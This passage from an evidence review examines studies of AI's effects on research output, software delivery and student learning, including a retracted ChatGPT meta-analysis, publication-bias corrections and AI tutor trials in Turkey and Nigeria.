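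Over six months, the researchers given Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the comparison group, but they did not submit or post significantly more papers. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimated 3.5% increase in papers, with an interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. An automated grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good.

Those who already used coding agents started 24% more projects than non-users and posted 27% more papers, and the grader scored their work 0.28 SD higher. A university that saw only this comparison might expect coding agents to increase the number of papers it produces by about a quarter, well above the top of the trial's interval.

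Early adopters differed from their colleagues in other ways. The same team surveyed 1,260 researchers before the trial began for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Regular use of coding agents was more than twice as common among people with typically male names as among those with typically female names, and 40% more common at top universities than elsewhere. Users had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The team warns against treating that lead as an effect of AI, since many users had probably started only recently and some of the lead is likely to predate their use of the tools.

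The randomised result has limits too. Six months is short for academic research, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. The interval for the effect on papers reaches 14.5%, so the trial cannot rule out that papers increased as much as projects did. Participants reported their own output. They had also joined a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably more interested in AI than most social scientists.

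The two groups' use of AI also differed only modestly. For example, 42% of those given Claude Code used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the comparison group. After the free period, 31% of the first group and 14% of the second paid for a subscription. The trial therefore measures the effect of two months' free access at a time when many other researchers were starting to use coding agents. It doesn't show what would happen if one group used these agents heavily and the other didn't use them at all.

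Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the study itself, which gives it an interest in a favourable result. But the researchers registered their outcomes in advance and reported finding no significant increase in papers.

Selection probably explains much of the gap between the 27% and 3.5% estimates, but some of the gap may be a real difference in effect. Many early adopters had more practice with coding agents than the trial participants did, and people who choose to use a tool may be those whose work it suits best.

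## Large gains in code written, small gains in software released

The social scientists who received Claude Code started more projects without clearly producing more papers. Two large observational studies from 2026 similarly found that software developers using AI wrote far more code but finished only a little more software. The measured effect of AI on output therefore depends on which output researchers count.

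### From lines of code to releases

A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes together as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request. When enough pull requests have passed review, the developers publish a release, a numbered version for users.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured commits, projects and releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code. It compared autocomplete, such as the original Copilot, with supervised agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. With all these tools, developers worked on 50% more projects and published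 30% more releases.

These totals are sums of separate estimates (for commits, 36% + 109% + 34%). The first estimate comes from people who adopted GitHub Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody has observed the full 180% rise in one group of developers.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They measured finished work mainly by the number of issues resolved. An issue is a task in a tracking system, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. Agents raised every measure of coding by 20–30%, but the rise in resolved issues was small and not statistically significant.

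| Measure | Autocomplete (Demirer and colleagues) | Supervised agents (Demirer and colleagues) | Agents in companies (Chen and Stratton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +23% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | – |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |
| Issues resolved | – | – | Not significant; at most +12% |

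### Matching developers on GitHub

Developers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with someone who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, after a similarly active 12 weeks. They chose the comparison group from a year earlier because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

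They then compared how much output changed for adopters and for their matches, as a percentage of each person's earlier average. The main figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when an initial burst of experimenting had faded.

Like any comparison of changes, this one assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without AI, and they did move in parallel before adoption. Demirer and colleagues also ran the same analysis on two products without AI. If the method only detects busy periods, these products should look just as effective as the AI tools. They estimated a 14% rise in commits for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and interpreted this as no long-run effect. For Docker, a tool for packaging software, the rise was 23%. Both are far below the 109% for supervised agents.

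Randomised trials also support the 36% estimate for autocomplete, which is well inside the interval from the company trials of Copilot. Those trials found 26% more pull requests. The figures for agents lack this support. METR's second trial found time savings of only 4% and 18% in its two groups, though it probably understated the savings.

The estimates for releases are less solid than those for commits. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change for only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users, those who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. This excludes anyone who published their first release after adopting AI, although helping such people is one way AI could increase the supply of software. The result also varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but by only about 1% among users of Copilot's supervised agent and not at all among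 users of OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code users also had the largest rise in commits, perhaps because they were more skilled to begin with.

Demirer and colleagues disclose that Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and supplied some of the data.

### Comparing companies that adopted at different times

Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI at different times. If one company adopts an agent in January and another in September, the second can show, until September, what would have happened at the first without the agent.

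Chen and Stratton assume that the companies would otherwise have followed similar paths. They justify this by arguing that much of the difference in when companies adopted comes from security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some companies for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a fast-growing company might also complete these steps faster. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of hiring, relies on a similar argument but compares companies by when their contract reviews took place, which removes some of the companies' own choice about when to adopt.

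A count of resolved issues could miss a gain if teams took on larger issues. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Agents may still have increased finished work. A rise of 5% or 10% would fit their data, but a rise of more than 12% would not, so finished work almost certainly grew by less than the estimated 23% for pull requests. They also found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision, which helps explain the difference.

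Figures from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, show a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review times were 91% longer. These are simple comparisons between teams, so the differences may partly reflect which teams chose to use AI.

Jellyfish checked Chen and Stratton's manuscript only for confidential information. A Jellyfish blog post on an early version of the paper reported both the faster coding and the lack of a significant increase in features shipped, but a Jellyfish announcement mentioned the first finding and not the second.

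### The bottleneck model

Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and can review twelve. If AI lets it write 28, it can still finish only twelve, 20% more than before, and writing more code will not help. Demirer and colleagues use a less strict version of this idea, in which extra output from one stage can partly make up for a shortage of human effort at the next.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the stage needs both in fixed proportions, as in the example. If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

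*[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output and 1 − θ is the weight on human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights and a 180% rise in the earlier stage's output (A = 2.8), the result is

*(0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24*

So 180% more input yields 24% more output. As A grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. An unlimited supply of code could therefore raise output by only 26%, so a team whose output is already up 24% can gain almost nothing more from faster coding.

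Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but θ = 0.75 fits the GitHub data best and raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%. The gain shrinks again at every later stage. Starting from autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code, the formula gives rises of 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests and 9% in releases, while the measured rises were 36%, 11% and 10%. The fit is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose both parameters to match these data, so it is not an independent test of the formula.

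For supervised agents, the study found much larger rises in commits and pull requests than the same parameters predict. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help directly with later stages.

### Why one study found 741% and the other 30%

The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of about 25 for lines of code, 5 for commits and 3 for pull requests. Their estimates for finished work are closer still, although they measure different things. One study found 20% more releases, and the other found at most 12% more resolved issues.

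The gap exists partly because Demirer and colleagues followed individuals from the time they started using a tool, while Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a company that had adopted one. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from when a company began using a business licence. Many engineers may not have tried the tool by then, and their unchanged output would lower the estimated effect. Engineers at the comparison companies may also have used AI through personal accounts, which would lower it further.

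Diluted use cannot explain the whole difference, though. By itself, it would reduce a 741% effect to 30% if only about 4% of engineers used the agents.

The code was different too. Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects, which were probably a sideline for many of the developers, since the median Copilot or Claude Code user made about three public commits a week before adopting a supervised agent. New personal projects have little old code to break and often no demanding reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains at one software company were concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones.

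Demirer and colleagues checked their coverage against GitHub's internal data on autonomous agents. The users they could identify did 73% of their agent work in public but were only 24% of all users of such agents. The other three-quarters may have had larger or smaller gains.

The size of the reported gain also depends on how the study averages developers. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average of their percentage gains is 55%, but their combined output rises by only about 11%. In the study's data, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with the published 109%.

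Lines of code are especially vulnerable to such problems. Developers were matched on commits, and before adoption the median Claude Code user was already changing 1,618 lines a week, compared with 468 for the matched developers. This gap is less worrying because the two groups had parallel trends before adoption. But agents also tend to write longer code for the same job, so some of the 741% is probably padding.

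Comparing users with non-users without such an adjustment would be much more misleading. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the analytics firm GitClear showing that daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves had a year earlier.

### Which output rises

Both studies support the claim that AI raises output, as measured by commits or pull requests. Lines of code also rose, but more code can be a drawback. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes research in which development sped up at first, while the code became more complex and stayed that way. There is moderate evidence that AI increases the output of finished software in public projects, but this remains unproven in companies.

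Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores to see whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

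The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them, and the data don't show which explanation is right. AI may still have increased the number of apps that people want. If monthly launches rose from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. The figures also leave out software that companies build for their own use and improvements to existing apps. Because they are trends without a comparison group, they are weaker evidence about AI's effect than the estimates for individual developers.

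### Whether finished software will catch up

The small gains may be temporary. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI in software engineering* raises the possibility that organisations have not yet adapted to agents. The bottleneck model allows for this, since its ceiling applies only if human effort at later stages stays the same. With equal weights and 180% more code, a 50% increase in review capacity would raise output by 80% instead of 24%. A company could get that capacity by moving developers from writing to reviewing, or by using AI to review. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

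The company that He and colleagues studied shows how this might happen. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, but automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat.

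This is encouraging for companies where most engineers have just begun to use agents. But He and colleagues counted pull requests, which were also the company's target, and did not show that customers received twice as many features. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment, so they may have missed problems that take longer to surface.

Code review seems to be under growing strain. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites newer Faros AI data in which the median time in review was 441.5% longer when organisations used AI most than when they used it least. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. Skipping review can speed up releases, but it removes a check on their quality.

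Neither of the two large studies followed agents long enough to settle the matter. Demirer and colleagues' main estimates stop 30 weeks after adoption. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many projects that companies had begun with that year's agents were probably unfinished.

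## Research on ChatGPT and learning: large published effects and a retraction

Unlike studies of coding assistants, which openly contradict each other, published summaries of research on AI in education agree so closely that some experts distrust them. According to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), all 39 meta-analyses of the subject found substantial benefits. A journal has since retracted one of the most cited, which reported an enormous benefit from ChatGPT. When other researchers corrected for missing negative results, the average benefit shrank to about a third of its original size, and it may be zero.

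### Wang and Fan's meta-analysis

On 6 May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They concluded that ChatGPT improved students' learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile. They also reported gains of about 0.46 SD in both higher-order thinking and students' perceptions of their learning.

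Wang and Fan drew policy advice from these figures, writing that governments "could introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education", as GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Readers opened the paper almost 400,000 times in its first month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). By the retraction, the journal's website listed 270 citations, and Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* puts the total above 500.

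The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. In the notice, the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, but did not list them. The editor also said that Wang and Fan had not replied to correspondence. Springer Nature has confirmed that it acted largely because of a complaint by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway. Their criticisms are therefore the best guide to what went wrong, but the journal has not publicly endorsed any specific one.

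### Errors that critics found

In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic describe many mistakes in copying data from the original studies. They also found that Wang and Fan gave inconsistent numbers of included studies and did not weight the studies properly, so small trials with extreme results may have counted too much.

The headline figure did not match Wang and Fan's own forest plot, a chart of every study's estimate and the pooled result. According to Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, the plot implied an effect of about 0.5 SD, roughly two-fifths less than the headline figure.

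*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the 51 underlying papers. One was a duplicate, one had been retracted, one did not compare students with and without ChatGPT, and one was itself a meta-analysis. In two more, students never used ChatGPT themselves. The remaining 45 papers provided 46 comparisons, because one had two control groups.

Both groups clearly received the same kind of teaching in only 4 of the 46 papers. In 17 the teaching differed, and in 16 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. For example, ChatGPT users got help with problems while the other students worked alone. Such a study can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of getting any help at all. The other 25 papers had too little detail to tell. In 14 comparisons, the only description of the control group was a label such as "lecture method".

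Many of the studies did not measure learning. Ten relied on outcomes such as motivation or students' own opinions. In eight others, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test, so a higher score might show only that ChatGPT was good at the test. Of the remaining 28 comparisons, 18 found significantly better results with ChatGPT, but both groups clearly had the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time in only 2 of those 18.

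A missing description does not prove that a comparison was unfair. When Lawson and colleagues counted every unclear case as acceptable, 29 of the 46 comparisons met all three conditions. The six studies that found no difference were no better designed, since none of them clearly met all three. Poor control groups therefore make the positive results hard to interpret, but do not show that better studies would have found no difference.

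The choice of control group seems to matter, though. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared feedback from AI with feedback from people. Students who got AI feedback performed 0.25 SD better, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). Comparing AI with human feedback is a much harder test than comparing it with no feedback, and a more useful one for a school that already has teachers.

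Of the 51 papers Wang and Fan reviewed, 31 had also been in an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which found an effect of 0.70 SD. The two results share much of the same evidence and weaknesses, so the earlier one adds only limited support to Wang and Fan's.

### How publication bias inflates results

Most of the studies were also small. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, pointed out that 33 of the 51 had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. Small trials are especially vulnerable to publication bias.

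Suppose 100 teams each test the same AI tutor with 30 pupils in each group, and the tutor truly raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations (SD). The standard error of each estimate is √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.26 SD, so by chance some teams will find a large benefit and others will find harm. A benefit is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.26 ≈ 0.51 SD, so a team that measures the true effect exactly will get a non-significant result.

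About 12 of the 100 teams will be lucky enough to exceed 0.51 SD, which means that each trial has a power of about 12%. If journals publish only these 12 trials, the average published effect is

*0.2 + 0.258 × (0.198 ÷ 0.118) ≈ 0.63 SD*

Here 0.258 is the standard error, 0.118 is the exact power, and 0.198 is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off for significance. The average published effect is three times the true effect, even though every team worked honestly.

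Pooling the 12 published trials makes the problem worse by adding false confidence. A meta-analysis would report an effect of 0.63 SD, with an interval from about 0.49 to 0.78 that excludes the true value.

Larger trials suffer much less from this problem:

| Pupils per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average published effect (truth: 0.2 SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.51 SD | 12% | 0.63 SD |
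| 100 | 0.28 SD | 29% | 0.37 SD |
| 400 | 0.14 SD | 81% | 0.22 SD |

Real journals publish some unsuccessful trials. Still, 18 of the 28 comparisons in Wang and Fan's collection that measured learning directly (64%) were significantly positive, while trials like those in the example would succeed only 12% of the time. Either the effects in the collected studies were much larger than 0.2 SD, perhaps because the control groups got less help, or many unsuccessful results are missing, including outcomes that teams measured but did not report.

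### How corrections work

Researchers can't read the unpublished studies, so they have to use patterns in the published ones to infer what is missing. One approach uses the tendency, shown in the table, for reported effects to be larger in smaller trials. Researchers plot each estimate against its standard error, fit a line through the points, and extend it to a standard error of zero, which represents a hypothetical study of unlimited size.

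The estimate depends on the shape of the line. For the three rows of the table, a straight line that gives more weight to the larger trials yields about 0.07 SD, well below the true 0.2, while a curve based on the square of the standard error yields about 0.2. But if the true effect were zero, the straight line would be exactly right and the curve would overestimate the effect. Researchers therefore need some idea of the true effect before they can choose the best method for estimating it.

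This approach also assumes that small trials don't have larger true effects. They might, because a researcher can supervise 30 pupils closely and make sure they use the tutor properly. In that case, the correction would wrongly remove a real benefit.

Selection models instead estimate how likely a non-significant result is to be published, and then give such results extra weight. Suppose that journals publish all 12 significant trials from the example, which average 0.63 SD, and about one in ten of the rest. That adds 9 trials with an average of about 0.14 SD, and the plain average of the 21 published trials is 0.42 SD. Counting each of the 9 ten times gives

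*(12 × 0.63 + 90 × 0.14) ÷ 102 ≈ 0.2 SD*

This recovers the truth only because the model has the right publication rate and the 9 published trials resemble the 79 missing ones. In practice, researchers estimate the rate from clues such as a sudden drop in the number of results just below the significance threshold.

Because each method can fail, some researchers combine several. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) presents software for Bayesian meta-analysis, which can average over competing models. The models differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they assume publication bias, and those that predict the data better get more weight. For example, if a model with an effect of 0.3 SD gets two-thirds of the weight and a model with no effect gets one-third, the average is 0.2 SD.

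### Corrected estimates

Six days after Wang and Fan's paper appeared, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues (2025) published a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Correcting for publication bias greatly reduced all three effects and removed the evidence of a benefit. The corrected results were consistent with either a benefit or no effect, so they do not show that ChatGPT doesn't help.

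In a later and much larger analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, many of which covered systems older than ChatGPT. They analyzed the individual studies' results instead of averaging the 67 published averages, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias.

After correction, the average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.000 to 0.323. Its lower end is exactly zero, as expected when models that assume no effect keep some of the weight. If the average is right, the gain would still be well worth having from a cheap tool.

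The corrected average was similar for studies published before and after 2023, so the arrival of chatbots made no clear difference. The team also looked for subgroups of studies in which AI helped consistently but found none.

### What the prediction interval means for a school

The interval from 0.000 to 0.323 describes the average effect across many settings, but a school choosing an AI tool needs to know the likely effect in its own. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD in this analysis. A pupil in the middle of the class would fall to about the 6th percentile at the lower end and rise to about the 97th at the upper end.

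If true effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies that they vary between settings with a standard deviation of about (1.908 + 1.521) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.87 SD. The chance of a negative effect in a new setting would then be about 41%. More studies would hardly narrow the range of effects to expect in a new school, because most of that range comes from differences between settings. With 1,840 unbiased and independent effects, the average would be uncertain by only about 0.04 SD in either direction.

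School programmes rarely change scores by anything like 1.5 SD, so much of the variation in published effects probably comes from flaws in the studies and differences in what they compared. The variation therefore doesn't show that a school buying an AI tutor runs a 41% risk of harming its pupils. *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?* (2026), by the education blogger Pedro, describes a meta-analysis that included effects of 5.70, 5.16 and 4.56 SD. Removing the outliers reduced the average effect on speaking skills from 1.48 to 0.65 SD.

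Given this interval, a school can't predict the effect of its own tool from the average effect of "AI". A good trial of that tool, with similar pupils and a test they take without AI, would be far more informative.

### Objections to the corrections

Corrections for publication bias are least reliable when studies vary a lot, as they do here. In *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023) warn that most methods perform poorly under some conditions, such as certain levels of heterogeneity. Averaging several models reduces dependence on any one of them, but it cannot help if they are all wrong in the same direction.

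Research on school closures during the pandemic shows how much the choice of method can change an estimate. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) reports a simple average loss of 0.13 SD, but different corrections of the same literature gave estimates ranging from a loss of 0.27 SD to a gain of 0.02 SD. The 0.196 for AI is likewise one reasonable estimate among several, and its credible interval covers only the uncertainty that the chosen models allow for.

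These methods also cannot correct for flaws in a study's design. If a trial let its ChatGPT group use ChatGPT in the final test, its result is misleading whether or not other results are missing. Nearly all the unfair comparisons that Lawson and colleagues found favoured ChatGPT, so even an estimate of 0.196 SD could be too high.

Publication bias also does not seem to affect every part of the literature equally. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, found no evidence of it across 37 studies. The pooled effect was 0.52 SD, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72.

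That is the best evidence against dismissing all the positive results. But effects were larger when AI was added to a teacher's lessons and when pupils spent more hours with it, so part of the gain may come from extra teaching. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, also found no sign of publication bias, but the effect it found on learning was small. Leaving out one study at a time gave estimates between 0.06 and 0.21 SD. Tests for publication bias can easily miss it when a meta-analysis contains only a few dozen studies.

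### Objections to pooling

Some researchers object to averaging the effects at all. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, called it "crazy" to pool every use of AI in education. She compared it to asking whether maths education works, which depends on how it is taught. In *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems* (2026), Pedro makes the same complaint about a meta-analysis with an average effect of 0.80 SD. He considers its methods solid but objects that it combined tutoring systems, adaptive learning platforms and chatbots, which have little in common as ways of teaching.

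The published averages also differ too much to be estimates of the same effect. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* (Zhang) found an effect of 1.193 SD for generative AI. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (Yeo and Lansford, 2025) reported a correlation of 0.53 between AI and cognitive outcomes. If the groups are equal in size, that corresponds to about 1.25 SD, more than twice the estimate for mathematics.

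This objection also applies to the corrected average of 0.196 SD, which is better used to check earlier claims than to measure what AI does for pupils. If someone argues from a pooled average that AI greatly improves learning, it is fair to reply that the same kind of average shrinks by two-thirds after correction, though the smaller average is still not a useful forecast.

Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, has tried a different remedy: keeping only good studies. He first audited 14 of the 39 positive meta-analyses and found serious flaws in all of them. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three hours a week of AI-supported teaching with others who had no study sessions. O'Neill then began his own meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments. According to The Hechinger Report, the preliminary results ranged from very helpful to very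 harmful and averaged roughly zero.

O'Neill's average is lower than the 0.196 SD of Bartoš and colleagues and much lower than the 0.52 SD for mathematics. The three projects cover different subjects and systems and use different standards for including studies, so each estimate may be accurate for the material it covers. All three imply that 0.867 SD is far too high as a general estimate.

### Incentives to publish large effects

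The first meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning had to rely on whatever studies researchers could finish fastest. Wang and Fan's paper appeared two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and Tuomi told 404 Media that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and often another year or more to publish. In *What counts as evidence in AI & ED*, Tuomi noted that Wang and Fan had copied Deng and colleagues' search terms, including the spelling mistakes, and had included studies from possibly predatory journals, which charge authors to publish with little real review.

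Researchers working quickly also tend to choose convenient tests. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examined the studies in two large meta-analyses and found that only 12% used standardised achievement tests. Tests that researchers write themselves are quicker to arrange and can closely match what the AI group practised, which tends to produce larger effects. In the language-learning meta-analysis that Pedro discusses, only 4 of 48 studies tested students again after a delay.

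Journals encourage positive results before anyone submits a paper. O'Neill found that two-thirds of calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. A researcher with a null result might reasonably conclude that these journals would not want it. Journals also gain prestige from citations, and papers that report a large effect of a famous product attract many of them.

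Media coverage and marketing then spread the claim more widely than its correction. Educational technology companies used Wang and Fan's paper to promote their products, and Forbes put it on a list of AI papers that everyone should read. The reanalysis by Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues came out within a week but received much less attention, and the retraction took almost a year. Citation counts don't reveal such problems, because people can cite a paper without checking it. The 14 meta-analyses that O'Neill audited have more than 3,000 citations in total and gain about 200 a month.

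In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh argues that these weaknesses affect much of the field, and reports that even some of its researchers call the work "fast science". Downes, who writes about learning technology, accepts that much of the research may be poor but disputes that this is new, recalling similar complaints about education research from more than twenty years ago. If he is right, the problem predates AI, and demand for quick answers about a popular product made it worse.

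Economics had a more extreme case. In late 2024, a doctoral student at MIT released a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a randomised rollout of AI to more than 1,000 scientists in a company's materials laboratory. It reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the work and newspapers covered it before it had passed peer review. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Correcting for publication bias would not have exposed the problem, because the correction methods all rely on the reported data being real.

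## AI tutors that improve practice but not always learning

At a Turkish high school, pupils who practised maths with a chatbot solved many more practice problems than their classmates, but did worse than them in an exam without it. Trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the UK found better results. Each trial tested a particular tool on particular pupils, so researchers can look for reasons why the results differ, which is harder with a pooled average for "AI in education".

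### The Turkish trial

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, on nearly 1,000 pupils in autumn 2023. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the answer when asked. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Those instructions also included the correct answer to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

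Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems. Some classes practised with GPT Base, some with GPT Tutor, and the rest with only their textbooks and notes.

Pupils with textbooks scored 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised the score by 14 percentage points (a relative gain of 48%) and GPT Tutor raised it by 36 points (127%). In the exam, the textbook group scored 32%. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower (a relative fall of 17%), while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower.

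GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with an interval from 0.04 to 0.35, so the harm could have been very small or quite serious. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 0.11 SD to a gain of 0.08 SD. GPT Tutor therefore had little or no effect on what pupils could do without it minutes later, even though it raised practice scores by about 1.3 SD.

Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam. Like METR's developers, both groups overestimated how much AI had helped them.

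### Why the plain chatbot did harm

Pupils with GPT Base most often asked for the answer. A pupil who copies a solution can skip remembering a method, trying it and working out why it fails, all of which the exam requires.

Another possibility is that GPT Base taught pupils incorrect maths. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that it was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times.

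Two findings suggest that copying mattered more. When GPT Base reasoned incorrectly about a practice problem, pupils scored lower on that problem but not clearly lower on the matching exam problem. Pupils who had learned the wrong method would be expected to repeat it in the exam. Pupils also lost about as many practice marks from the chatbot's arithmetic slips as from its reasoning errors. Pupils who followed the working would probably have caught more of the slips.

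For problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. About two-thirds of the harm might remain even if the chatbot never made a mistake, but the data are also compatible with no harm. This uncertainty matters because current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did. They mislead pupils less often, but pupils also have more reason to copy their answers.

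### Performance with AI and ability without it

A pupil's practice score with a chatbot measures what the two can do together, while an exam without it measures what the pupil can do alone. The right measure depends on the purpose. An employer may care mainly about the finished work, while a school usually wants pupils to be able to do the maths themselves.

The gap between gains in practice and gains in learning can be very large. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments, describes a trial in which 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better during training than those without it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 0.05 SD lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. A week later they did somewhat better at modifying code, but the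 evidence for that was weak.

AI companies can see how millions of people use their products, but Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these data show tasks and outputs, not whether users are becoming more capable on their own. For example, pupils may hand in perfect homework whether they learn from the AI's answers or just copy them.

### Nigeria: extra sessions after school

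*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank after-school programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs on their English curriculum with Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep pupils on task. The comparison group had normal lessons but no after-school sessions.

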